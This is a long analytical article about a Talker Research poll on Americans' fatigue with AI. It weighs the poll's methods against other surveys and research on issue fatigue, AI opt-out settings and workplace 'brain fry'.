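Talker's 69% is the highest figure for any use of AI, but the surveys asked different questions. Someone who never opens a chatbot but reads the AI summaries above search results could reasonably tell Talker they use AI and tell Pew they don't use chatbots. There may be many such people, since 60% of adults in Pew's survey said they read these summaries. In YouGov's April survey, 31% never used AI tools and another 6% weren't sure. Talker's 69% is therefore a bit high but quite believable.

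Talker has the lowest figure of the three for daily use, which is somewhat reassuring because a panel full of AI enthusiasts should have produced a high one. Talker's sample seems to have slightly too many people who have tried AI and too few who rely on it. The surveys are closer on regular use. In Talker's survey, 37% used AI at least a few times a week, and in YouGov's April survey, 39% used AI tools at least weekly. However, YouGov's sample also consists of volunteers and could share some of Talker's faults.

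Having too many AI users in the sample would barely change the 54% who said they were tired. If users were 20 points more likely than non-users to say so, cutting their share of the sample from 69% to YouGov's 63% would lower the 54% by only 1.2 points. That gap would have to be about 67 points to lower it to 50%. If the sample is badly wrong about how many Americans are tired of hearing about AI, the cause is probably something other than how many people in it use AI.

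### Polls as advertising

Marshall, who has written about pollsters like Talker for more than 15 years, objects to their reasons for running these polls. He argues that the only real point of the psychic poll was to promote Talker. The company asked 2,000 people a series of questions, searched the answers for a headline and got links to its website from the outlets that covered the story. He thinks the promotion works just as well when a journalist makes fun of the result.

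Marshall also questions whether young people are more likely than others to think they are psychic. He cites a 2017 YouGov poll in which 32% of people aged 18 to 34 said they'd had a psychic moment, about the same as older people. In a 2025 Gallup poll, young adults were no more open to the paranormal than their elders. The questions differed from Talker's, and having one psychic moment is a weaker claim than being psychic, but these polls give little reason to think young people are unusual in this respect.

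Talker's figure of 30% for Generation Z is also the kind that opt-in polls most easily get wrong, because it measures an uncommon belief among young adults. Talker requires at least 80 respondents to report on a group, but even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 10 points around a figure of 30%.

The AI survey used the same questionnaire and respondents, so Marshall's point about advertising also applies to it. That point helps explain why Talker ran the poll and why the 54% is in the first sentence of the story. But a company that wants publicity can still count the answers correctly, and the 54% is much more reliable than the 30% because it is based on all 2,000 respondents rather than one generation.

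### What AAPOR membership covers

Talker at least discloses most of the sample's weaknesses on its own website, including the use of volunteers, the lack of weighting and the absence of people who are not online.

Talker Research belongs to AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, which recognises this openness. To join, a company submits two survey reports, and two reviewers check that they disclose what the rules require. Membership is free, and AAPOR asks for new reports every two years.

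AAPOR had not assessed the quality of Talker Research's methodology. When Talker joined, though, it called the membership an "accreditation", and Tim Haslam, the chief executive of its parent company, said it signalled a commitment to "best-in-class methodology".

Talker's disclosure is also incomplete by AAPOR's standards. AAPOR members should name the supplier of any panel they use and describe any quotas. Talker's methodology page names no supplier and describes quotas only in general terms. Members must provide further details of their methods within 30 days if someone asks. A journalist who wanted to use the 54% could ask Talker which panels the respondents came from, what quotas it set and how many people it removed.

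## Being tired of hearing about AI

Even if everyone in Talker's 54% was thinking of talk about AI and not of using it, they could have meant different things. Communication researchers use the term "issue fatigue" for weariness with a subject that has been heavily covered in the news for a long time. They have studied its components, its causes and how people behave when they have it. Most of the detailed work deals with political news in Germany and Switzerland, so it can only suggest what Americans meant.

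### What issue fatigue is

In August 2012, Kuhlmann, Schumann and Wolling asked 366 people in Germany whether any subject in the media had made them think, "I don't want to see or hear any more of it!" That complaint is the title of their 2014 paper, *„Ich will davon nichts mehr sehen und hören!“* Of these people, 51% named a subject from recent months, and another 9% named one from recent years. The most common answers were the euro crisis and a scandal around Christian Wulff, Germany's former president.

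The total of 60% isn't directly comparable to Talker's 54%, because it counts people who were tired of any subject. Only about 12% of the respondents named the euro crisis. Talker's question named AI and needed only a "Yes", so its figure is almost certainly higher than an open question would have produced. The German percentages are also rough, because students recruited the respondents, who were younger and better educated than the general population.

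Later work made the idea more precise. Gurr, Schumann and Metag (2022), in *Negative effects of long-lasting media attention to public issues on recipients*, define issue fatigue as a negative state of mind that comes from feeling overexposed to an issue the news media have covered intensively for weeks or months. It has three components:

- The person has become less willing to take in information about the issue.
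- They feel there is more information about it than they can handle.
- They feel increasingly bored, annoyed or angry about it.

A person must have all three to some degree. Someone who is bored with AI but doesn't feel swamped by it doesn't qualify. The definition also requires a change over time, since a person who never cared about AI hasn't become tired of it.

The list leaves out worry, which has less predictable effects. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may read everything they can find about it, or may avoid the subject. Only the person who avoids it looks tired of hearing about AI, and their reason is fear rather than repetition.

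General news avoidance is broader than issue fatigue, in which people usually still follow the news but want less of one subject. In Germany, 72% of adults actively avoid the news at least occasionally and 15% do so often, according to figures from the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report cited in Leibniz-HBI's *News Fatigue*.

Many Americans were tired of news in general before ChatGPT existed. *Republicans are more likely than Democrats to suffer from news fatigue* (Price, 2020) cites a Pew survey of more than 12,000 adults in which 66% felt worn out by the amount of news. Anyone who feels that way could truthfully tell Talker they are tired of hearing about AI. Talker didn't ask the same question about any other subject, so its survey can't show whether people are more tired of AI than of immigration or celebrities, for example. If 70% had said they were tired of hearing about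 politics, the 54% who said so about AI would look rather low.

### Three people who would answer yes

Someone who is sick of AI advertising, because every app they open offers them an assistant they didn't ask for, would answer "Yes" to Talker's question. They may still enjoy reading about AI in the newspaper. Advertising researchers call being tired of adverts "wearout". Gurr and colleagues distinguish it from issue fatigue because an advert tries to persuade people and repeats the same message, while news reports on an issue differ from one another. A company could relieve this person's irritation by advertising less, even if the news stayed the same.

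Someone exhausted by alarming news about lost jobs and machines escaping human control probably feels that there is too much of it, and may be angry. Whether they have issue fatigue depends on whether they still want to know more. They don't have it if they keep reading late into the night, however drained they feel, but they may well have it if they have started to skip the stories.

A third person is bored because their colleagues talk about AI at every lunch. Gurr and colleagues accept that people can hear about an issue second-hand, so these conversations can contribute to issue fatigue. But the colleagues might be swapping tips about chatbots rather than discussing the news, and the person may not feel overloaded. In that case, changing the subject at lunch would be enough to relieve the boredom.

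All three would count equally towards the 54%, but only the reader of alarming news is likely to have issue fatigue.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers haven't always agreed on what counts as fatigue with an issue. Metag and Arlt, in *Das Konstrukt Themenverdrossenheit und seine Messung* (2016), tested a scale on 500 people in Germany, using the arrival of refugees as the issue. Their version of fatigue had five parts, including the beliefs that the coverage was of low quality and that it was hostile or manipulative. Gurr and colleagues treat a poor opinion of the coverage as a possible cause of fatigue rather than part of it. This seems the better choice, because a person can think the reporting on an issue is excellent and still be tired of the issue.

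In *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News*, Gurr and Metag (2021) measured fatigue by asking people to rate nine statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). Four were about overload, such as "I feel overloaded from the amount of news on this issue". Two were about emotions ("This issue gets on my nerves" and "This issue makes me angry"). The other three were about interest, such as "I follow this issue with attention", and they reversed the scores for these. A person's fatigue score was the average of all nine.

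An average can be high even when one of the three components is missing. Someone who feels overloaded, annoyed and angry but still follows the issue closely might fully agree with six of the nine statements and fully disagree with the other three. Their score would be (4 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 1)/9, or about 3.7, which is well above the midpoint of 3, even though they don't have issue fatigue by the stricter definition.

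The issue in this study was Brexit, as seen from Switzerland in the spring of 2019, when Britain kept postponing its departure from the European Union and the Swiss media covered the delays extensively. Even so, the average score was 2.7 in each of three survey waves, a little below the midpoint, though some respondents were surely very tired of the issue. No published survey of Americans in early 2026 seems to have used a scale like this for AI. It would give a much better idea of how tired people were than a single "Yes".

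### What brings it on

The obvious explanation for fatigue is that people hear too much about an issue. The best test of this is a follow-up study, *What Leads to Audience Issue Fatigue?* (Gurr and Metag, 2023), which compared people's answers with what their own news sources had published. Coders analysed 1,275 reports about Brexit from 36 Swiss newspapers, websites and television programmes. The researchers matched these with the news habits of 636 people from the same three-wave survey.

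People who received more reports did not become significantly more tired of Brexit. They did become slightly more tired of it when the reports repeated old information, presented the issue in a complicated way, or focused on political tactics instead of substance. Negative or sensational reporting made no clear difference. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) in any of the three features that mattered raised fatigue by only 0.04 standard deviations.

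The study doesn't rule out that the amount of coverage tires people. It left out social media and conversations, where people may hear a great deal about an issue. Some respondents may also have become tired of Brexit before the study began and cut down on news about it, which would hide the effect. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the 54% were tired because AI was in the news so often. They may have been tired of hearing the same things about it. In AI news, the counterpart of tactical reporting would be stories about which company or country is winning the AI race, although the Swiss study didn't look at AI news.

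The German respondents complained about the quality of the coverage too. On a scale from 1 to 5, they agreed most strongly that reports on their chosen subject were not entertaining and contained many opinions they did not share (both 3.7). They agreed much less that the subject had a negative effect on their own lives (1.9). People may tire most easily of a subject that seems important to everyone else but has little to do with them.

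Many Americans may be tired of hearing about AI because they expect it to affect society more than their own lives. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. This gap is consistent with that explanation, but YouGov didn't ask respondents whether they were tired of hearing about AI.

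### What Americans hear and feel

Surveys measure what Americans know about AI better than how much they hear about it. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 12% felt they knew a great deal about AI and 35% a good amount. Knowledge is a poor substitute for exposure, because a person can hear about AI often and learn nothing, or learn a lot by using it at home. Talker's first question comes closer to measuring exposure, but it mixed how often people heard about AI with where they came across it.

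A count of news stories could show whether there was more AI news in the US in March 2026 than a year earlier, but it would miss adverts, social media posts and conversations. For people who are sick of adverts, it would be more useful to know how many AI adverts they see in a week and how they react to them. A survey on that would need careful reading if a company selling advertising, or an alternative to it, had paid for it.

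Pollsters rarely ask people directly whether they are tired of AI. YouGov came close in its spring survey, which let people choose any number of words from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI. The table groups the words by tone, whereas YouGov listed them by popularity.

| Tone | Feeling about advances in AI | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | Cautious | 54% |
| | Concerned | 47% |
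| | Skeptical | 38% |
| | Scared | 23% |
| | Overwhelmed | 14% |
| Interested or pleased | Curious | 31% |
| | Hopeful | 23% |
| | Impressed | 21% |
| | Excited | 16% |
| Neither | Indifferent | 11% |

YouGov's list has no "tired", "bored" or "annoyed", so it can't confirm or refute Talker's figure. "Overwhelmed" and "indifferent" are closest to two of the components of issue fatigue, and few people chose either. If more than half of Americans had issue fatigue in the full sense, one might expect more than 14% to feel overwhelmed. But YouGov asked about advances in the technology, and a person can be calm about those and still feel overwhelmed by the number of articles about AI. The result is weak evidence that most people who answered "Yes" to Talker felt something milder than issue fatigue.

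Almost a third of YouGov's respondents were curious about AI, which seems inconsistent with the public having lost interest. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found in March that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Brexit news in the spring of 2019 was largely about postponements, while AI was still surprising people. If repetition tires an audience, people should tire more slowly of a subject that keeps surprising them.

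### Whether tired people stop paying attention

A campaign adviser who concludes from the 54% that people will soon stop paying attention to AI is assuming that tired people will try to avoid the subject and succeed, that avoiding the coverage will make them care less about AI itself, and that their tiredness will last.

People who are tired of an issue avoid news about it, but only somewhat. In the Brexit survey, Gurr and Metag compared each person with themselves at different times, which removes the influence of anything stable about them, such as their upbringing. When someone's fatigue rose by one point, they skipped Brexit stories more often, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and stopped reading or let their attention drift more often, by 0.21 points. Fatigue and the other attitudes in the model explained less than 5% of the changes in how often a person skipped stories. The true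 effect could be larger, because the people who left the survey after the first wave were more tired of Brexit than those who stayed.

Fatigue had no significant effect on whether people avoided talking about Brexit. The researchers suggest that people may use conversation to vent or to catch up on what they have skipped. The German study, by Kuhlmann and colleagues, had similar results. People were more likely to follow a tiresome subject half-heartedly on television (2.9 out of 5) than to turn away from it (2.6). When the subject came up in conversation, they were much more likely to join in (3.4) than to resist (2.2).

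People who avoid a subject completely no longer hear about it and have little reason to be tired of it, so those who say they are tired of it are mostly people who still pay it some attention. Some of the "No" answers in Talker's survey may have come from people who had already stopped paying attention to AI.

People who avoid AI coverage may still think AI is important. According to Gurr and colleagues, people can want less news about an issue while still considering it just as important as before. They can also be tired of a broad label and still care about particular matters under it. The researchers give the example of the coronavirus, a label that covers vaccinations, school closures and travel bans. "AI" covers even more, and someone tired of hearing the word may still go to a council meeting about a data centre near their home.

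Gurr and colleagues also regard issue fatigue as temporary. A person may take a break from a subject and return to it later, or may come across it by chance on social media and be annoyed again. An answer from March 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how the same person felt in November.

### AI's importance to the public during 2026

If Americans had been losing interest in AI, they should have come to see it as less important compared with other issues during the year. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. In a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,001 adults in April 2026, only 1% gave an answer in the category "Advancement of computers/technology", where AI most naturally belongs (Gallup, 2026). Government and poor leadership were named by 28%, the economy in general by 13%, and immigration and the cost of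 living by 11% each.

This can't be a sign that people had grown tired of AI, because technology had been at 1% or less in every month since October 2025 and had little room to fall. People answer the question with whatever is most on their minds at the moment, and war in the Middle East rose from less than 1% in February to 8% in April. Few people name many of the subjects they care about, such as the environment, which was also at 1%. Some respondents who were worried about AI may have said "jobs" instead, although only 2% named unemployment.

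People gave AI far more weight when a pollster brought it up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting technological innovation, so respondents weren't simply calling everything important. But the poll didn't make them choose between AI and the price of food, as Gallup's question in effect does.

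AI seems to have become more prominent after Talker's survey. In August, Wilkins (2026) reported in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, on the technology site Futurism, that Americans were becoming more familiar with AI. Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

AI may have changed very few votes, since candidates often talk about subjects that don't decide how people vote. But politicians don't usually focus a campaign on a subject they think voters are ignoring, so the campaign is still some evidence against the prediction that a tired public would start to ignore AI.

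It doesn't show whether the people in Talker's 54% kept following AI news, however. Some of them may have stopped while other people started, which would leave the national figures unchanged. A pollster could find out by asking people how tired they are of hearing about AI, then asking the same people some months later how closely they have been following it.

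## Being unable to escape AI

People who are tired of hearing about AI may want to get away from it, and 46% of Talker's respondents said it felt as if they never could. But a person who finds AI impossible to escape could mean any of three things:

- They hear about AI constantly.
- They meet it in products they already use, whether or not they notice.
- They have no way to refuse it, for example because their hospital has decided to use it.

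A person can have one of these problems without the others. A retired man with no smartphone may hear about AI on every news bulletin and never use it, while someone who ignores the news may get an AI answer whenever they look up a recipe. Talker's 46% comes from a question about how often people hear about AI, so it covers only the first kind of case.

### Hearing about AI everywhere

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Their question covered everything people had ever heard, so it doesn't show how often AI comes up on an ordinary day.

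Browsing records give a better idea of how often people come across AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* took 900 adults who had agreed to install a tracking app and searched the pages they visited in March 2025 for AI terms. Of these adults, 93% visited at least one page that mentioned AI, but such pages made up only 7% of all visits. The typical person in that 93% visited such pages 60 times that month, or about twice a day.

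Most of the mentions were minor, such as a headline in a sidebar or a product with an "AI-powered" feature. Only 8% of people opened a news story that discussed AI in depth. This suggests that Americans often see the term "AI" but rarely read much about it. AI could still feel inescapable, because people don't choose what appears in a sidebar.

The study did not count phone apps, television, conversations or most of people's social media feeds, so the real exposure was higher. It also took place a year before Talker's survey.

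### Using AI without noticing

In late 2024, Gallup and Telescope asked 3,975 adults from a random panel which of six common products they had used in the past week. According to Gallup (2025), 99% had used at least one product that relies on AI, but only 36% said they had used one that does. The products included navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps and streaming services, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025).

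Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without being aware of it. Some of them may just define AI more narrowly. A person who checks the weather forecast may know that software helped produce it and still not call that software AI. Hardly anyone escapes AI as Gallup defines it, but that definition includes weather apps, which few people would want to escape.

AI summaries in search results are a better test, because they appear without anyone asking for them. In the browsing study, 58% of people made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that 18% of all the Google searches produced one. The share was 60% for searches that began with a question word such as "why", and 8% for searches of one or two words.

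These summaries have since become very common. Google counts more than 2.5 billion monthly users of its version, AI Overviews, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. That presumably includes people who would rather not see them. In Gottfried and colleagues' February survey, 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

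Asking people how often they "use" AI probably misses much of their contact with it. In Pew Research Center (2026), about two-thirds of respondents said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while only 37% of Talker's said they used it a few times a week or more. The samples differ, but the wording may also matter, because a person can "interact" with a search summary they never wanted. Even the higher figure covers only the contact people notice, since Pew's question begins "Just your impression".

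### How much control people feel they have

Pew has also asked Americans about their control over AI, in two surveys drawn from its random panel. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults about control over AI in their lives. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) asked 3,488 adults how much say they had over the use of AI by doctors and other providers.

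| Answer | AI in their lives (June 2025) | AI in their healthcare (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no control or say | 57% | 53% |
| Have some | 30% | 16% |
| Have quite a bit or a great deal | 13% | 17% |
| Not sure how much they have | – | 14% |
| Would like more | 61% | 63% |
| Are comfortable with what they have | 17% | 21% |
| Not sure whether they want more | 21% | 16% |

These figures are better evidence that many Americans feel unable to refuse AI than Talker's 46% is, because they come from random samples and questions about control. The share who wanted more control over AI in their lives had also risen from 55% in 2024.

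However, wanting more control over AI is different from wanting to escape it. In the 2025 survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Since 61% wanted more control, at least 34% of adults must have been willing to accept help and also wanted more control. They may be happy to have a chatbot plan a holiday but not to have one added to their email without their asking.

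### Off switches and what they leave running

Companies often add AI to a product first and offer a way to turn it off later, if at all. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, covers both avoiding AI features and keeping companies from training their AI on users' data. A setting that does one may not do the other.

In November 2026, Google Search still had no setting to turn off AI Overviews, as Tangermann (2026) complained in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. Years earlier, Google had warned on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that leaving an experimental AI programme "will not disable all AI Overviews". People have to find workarounds for themselves. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, recommends two that avoid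 many of the AI results, and an academic writing in CNA's *I don’t want AI in my online search* (2026) considers it technically possible to remove AI answers from the page.

On 30 November, Google announced a setting that will let people keep their search history while stopping Google from training AI on their future searches (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*). AI Overviews will still appear, because the setting only affects what Google does with the data. Website owners can now keep their pages out of the AI results, but people searching can still get an AI answer based on other sites.

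Mozilla went further with its Firefox browser. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, has a switch called "Block AI enhancements". According to Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch*, it covers translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews, a chatbot in the sidebar and any AI features that Mozilla adds later. The switch doesn't affect websites, so someone who turns it on will still see AI Overviews on Google.

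Microsoft has been adding switches to turn off AI one product at a time. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major Teams AI U-turn following user revolt*, reported that in July, after a backlash from users, the company said it would let people turn off three AI features in Teams, its program for meetings and messages. By October it was testing a switch in its Edge browser that turns off AI running on the user's own computer, but not AI running on Microsoft's servers. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, found it unclear exactly which features the switch covers.

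Few people seem to use such switches. *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026), by Mozilla's chief executive, reports that in the months after Firefox got its switch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. This suggests that most Firefox users don't much mind the AI in their browser, though some may never have found the setting. Others may have had nothing to turn off, since *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (Privacy Guides, 2026) reports that the features are off until a user chooses them.

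The 1% is also consistent with Talker's 46%, because blocking link previews wouldn't help someone who is sick of hearing about AI at work and on television.

### How 46% and 41% fit together

Talker reported that 46% of Americans find AI nearly impossible to escape and that 41% believe they could effectively get away from it. These findings are compatible because they come from different questions. The 46% described how often they hear about AI now, while the 41% answered a hypothetical question about escaping it, which the questionnaire defined as finding "a way to not allow it into your life". A person can see adverts for chatbots everywhere and still be confident of never using one.

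Talker's published totals don't establish how many respondents gave both answers. The shares add up to 87%, so the two groups could have no overlap, with 13% of respondents in neither. Everyone in the 41% could also have chosen "I can never escape it". If the two answers were unrelated, about 19% of respondents (0.46 × 0.41) would have given both.

Talker asked how *effectively* people could escape AI, so the 41% also doesn't measure how easy it would be. Moving somewhere with no internet access, for example, would be very effective but difficult.

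### What escape would cost

The plans for escaping AI that Talker printed would all be expensive or inconvenient. Two were the lakeside cabin and the destroyed phone. A third respondent thought the only way was to "completely cut yourself off" by staying offline and not answering calls from unknown numbers, but someone who did this could still hear about AI on television.

The cabin would work best because it would remove both the talk about AI and the products that contain it, but most people with jobs or children could only stay there for a holiday. Destroying a phone would get rid of its apps, but also of an easy way to reach family or find an address, and colleagues would still talk about AI. Staying at home with the television would be a poor escape because AI comes up in adverts and on the news.

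Talker probably picked these replies because they were entertaining, and other respondents may have had more modest plans, such as changing a few settings. Still, all three people would give up a device or the internet, not just AI. That makes some sense, because avoiding every product on Gallup's list would mean doing without navigation, weather and streaming apps, and giving up the phone as well might then be only a small further loss.

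### When someone else decides

Someone who dislikes an AI browser feature can generally choose not to use it, but a job applicant or an employee has much less choice about AI. Talker's 41% might therefore give the wrong impression that anyone bothered by AI can opt out.

Suppose a woman applies for a job and the employer's software ranks her application before any person reads it. She hasn't used AI, and no setting on her phone or computer can prevent this. She may never learn that it happened. If she does, she can ask for a person to read her application instead, but the employer can refuse, and she may worry that asking will count against her. She can also withdraw and apply to employers that don't use similar software. If most employers in her field use it, she would have to stop looking for work in that field to avoid it.

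Patients are in a somewhat similar position. In the healthcare survey by Yam and colleagues, 46% of adults weren't sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and only 16% said that one had. Patients can't refuse AI they don't know about, and 72% of adults thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them when they use it. 56% wanted to know even if the AI was only scheduling an appointment. But knowing isn't enough to let patients refuse AI if their only alternative is to find another doctor.

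An employee whose manager tells her to use AI at least knows about it. She can object, ask for an exception or quietly do the work by hand. The new Teams settings would help her if her employer left the choice to her, but not if her manager insisted on AI notes from every meeting. If she refused then, she could get a worse appraisal or even lose her job.

Most American workers could probably avoid using AI at work in 2025. Nearly half of the more than 22,000 workers Gallup surveyed that autumn used it in their jobs at least a few times a year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By February 2026, 13% of workers used it every day, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*, and people were most likely to use it when it suited their work and their employer supported it. But support can mean anything from paying for a subscription to ordering workers to use AI, and Gallup's figures don't show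 how many of those using it were free to refuse.

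## Being tired of using AI

Talker's story opens with "The fatigue is setting in" and explains this fatigue almost entirely through two accounts of people at work. In a June 2025 *Forbes* article, Castrillon blames the exhaustion on pressure from employers, complicated technology and human psychology. Talker Research also reports that Khare, who builds AI infrastructure, used AI to write code and was consumed by reviewing and editing the results.

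Both may well be right about the workplace. But Talker didn't ask its respondents why they were tired, and only 16% of them used AI every day.

### Use fatigue and burnout

Use fatigue is tiredness caused by working with AI tools, and it may pass after a night's sleep. Burnout lasts much longer. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025) describes it as a chronic state of exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness at work. The World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Someone with a headache after an afternoon of correcting a chatbot's summaries has use fatigue, but if they still like their job and are good at it, they aren't burnt out.

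Writers use "AI fatigue" to mean different things. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, defines it as exhaustion at the relentless pace of AI progress, which a person could feel without using AI much. Other writers use it for the strain of checking AI's work, so different surveys of "AI fatigue" may not measure the same thing.

### Checking instead of doing

An AI tool produces a draft within seconds or minutes. The person who asked for it then has to decide whether it is right and, if not, fix it or ask for another version, which they must also check. Judging drafts takes up time they used to spend making things.

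In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Gəruslu (2026) gives the example of engineers who asked AI for code to check data for errors and received long answers with alternative versions, optional settings and extra functions. The hard part was choosing between versions that all looked plausible. Khare said this is tiring because writing code used to give him a break between hard decisions. In an interview covered by Futurism, he compared himself to a judge at an assembly line that never ends.

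People who supervise several AI agents at once have even more to check. According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), they also have to reconcile conflicting results and keep track of intermediate steps.

Much of the evidence for this explanation is anecdotal. For the review, Gəruslu collected eight sources in the summer of 2025, seven of them blogs and similar pieces by practitioners. The review also cites Khare. AI tools have improved a lot since that summer. They probably make fewer mistakes in a given task, but people also give them bigger tasks, so the total amount of checking may have risen or fallen.

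Students describe the same strain. *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (Miranda, Parreño and Rivera, 2026) analysed answers from 1,054 university students in the Philippines and classed 310 of them as describing cognitive overload. Some were exhausted from checking so many outputs, and others had to keep rereading because the AI gave different answers each time. The results show that use fatigue isn't limited to programmers or paid work, but they don't show how common it is, because the researchers asked students directly what harm frequent AI use had done to their habits, motivation or focus.

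### Filling the time that AI saves

AI can also tire people by making it easy to take on more work. Khare used to spend a whole day on one problem and now might work on six, because each "only takes an hour with AI". He finds switching between them exhausting. He wrote that in one quarter he shipped more code, and felt more drained, than in any other of his career. In Talker's story, he advises using the time saved for rest.

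The best-known study of this is by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, who described their unfinished research in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed people at work two days a week. They also interviewed more than 40 employees about what they now attempted, how they spent their time and how they felt at the end of the day.

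In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said work had intensified in three ways:

- People took on tasks that would once have been someone else's job, or that nobody would have attempted.
- They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer real breaks.
- They kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background.

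The company did not require anyone to use AI. People enjoyed the extra speed at first, but it raised expectations, so they relied on AI more and took on still more work. Ye was surprised that people described feeling momentum while prompting, but feeling busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. One employee said that "you don't work less" with AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*).

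This is good evidence of how AI can add to people's work, but it comes from one technology company and has no comparison group. The researchers warned of burnout as a risk but did not report measuring it.

Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* covers a larger data set from Multitudes, a company that tracks the work of software teams. More than 500 developers completed 27.2% more code changes on average and submitted 19.6% more code outside their normal hours. Multitudes did not prove that AI caused either increase. Even if AI did, developers who produce more code overall will also submit more outside their normal hours, without necessarily working longer.

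A survey of the South Korean workforce points the other way. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 how AI had changed the time they spent on particular tasks. Those who had used it in the past week reported working 3.8% less on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. They spent much of the saved time on leisure during working hours. The amount of time people saved had almost no correlation with how much more they produced (0.008), which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that saved time generally turns into more work. People who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs.

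The Korean figures are people's own estimates, and about half the users had saved little or no time. But the sample covers a whole workforce, so it is a better guide to the typical worker than a sample from one American technology company. The Berkeley study may be a better guide to people who use AI heavily and whose employers will always take more output.

### Learning tools that keep changing

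Khare also felt trapped by new models, tools and methods, which left him studying when he wanted to work. A person spends weeks learning one tool, then a better one comes out and some of what they learned stops being useful. If they don't switch, they worry about falling behind.

This explanation has less direct evidence than the others. *At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI forces software developers to retrain continually, but it is a position paper and notes that few studies measure burnout or stress among people who program with AI.

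Feng and colleagues surveyed 442 software professionals about the demands of their work, the help and freedom they had, and their burnout. Those whose demands were one standard deviation higher scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher on burnout. Burnout was lower among those with more freedom and more time and training to learn AI (by 0.36 standard deviations), and among those who felt positively about AI (by 0.25). This fits the idea that people suffer when they have to keep up with AI without help. However, some of the questions about demands were about work in general, such as whether people had more than they could do well. Overworked people burn out with or without AI, and a single survey can't show that AI caused the overwork.

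### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, the same month as Talker's survey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published figures on how common fatigue from using AI is, based on a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. People who had it described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

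Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported that 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry." ITPro reported rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers.

Checking AI's work seems to be a large part of the problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People felt more productive with up to three AI tools, but much less so with four or more. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

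These are correlations in people's own reports. A chaotic job may make someone more tired and lead them to need more AI tools, even if the tools don't cause the tiredness. BCG also advises companies on how to introduce AI, so it benefits from the conclusion that companies need to manage AI better.

The 14% is a useful comparison for Talker's 54% because both surveys asked whether something ever happens or has "ever" happened. BCG asked AI users about a specific kind of mental fatigue, while Talker asked everyone about being tired of hearing about AI or using it. Talker's broader question got a yes from almost four times the share of respondents.

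*Can AI actually lead to a heavier workload?*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a higher figure from a survey for ResumeTemplates.com, which sells CV templates. In that survey, 37% of 1,250 American office workers said they had experienced "AI fatigue", though it is unclear what they understood by the term. 31% said their workload had grown since their employer introduced AI, and 16% said it had shrunk.

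### When AI makes work less tiring

BCG's survey also found less burnout among people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks. Bedard and colleagues distinguish brain fry, which is short-term mental fatigue, from burnout, which is emotional exhaustion, so the two findings are compatible. For example, an accountant could end the day with a headache from checking AI's figures and still feel better about the job because it no longer involves typing up invoices.

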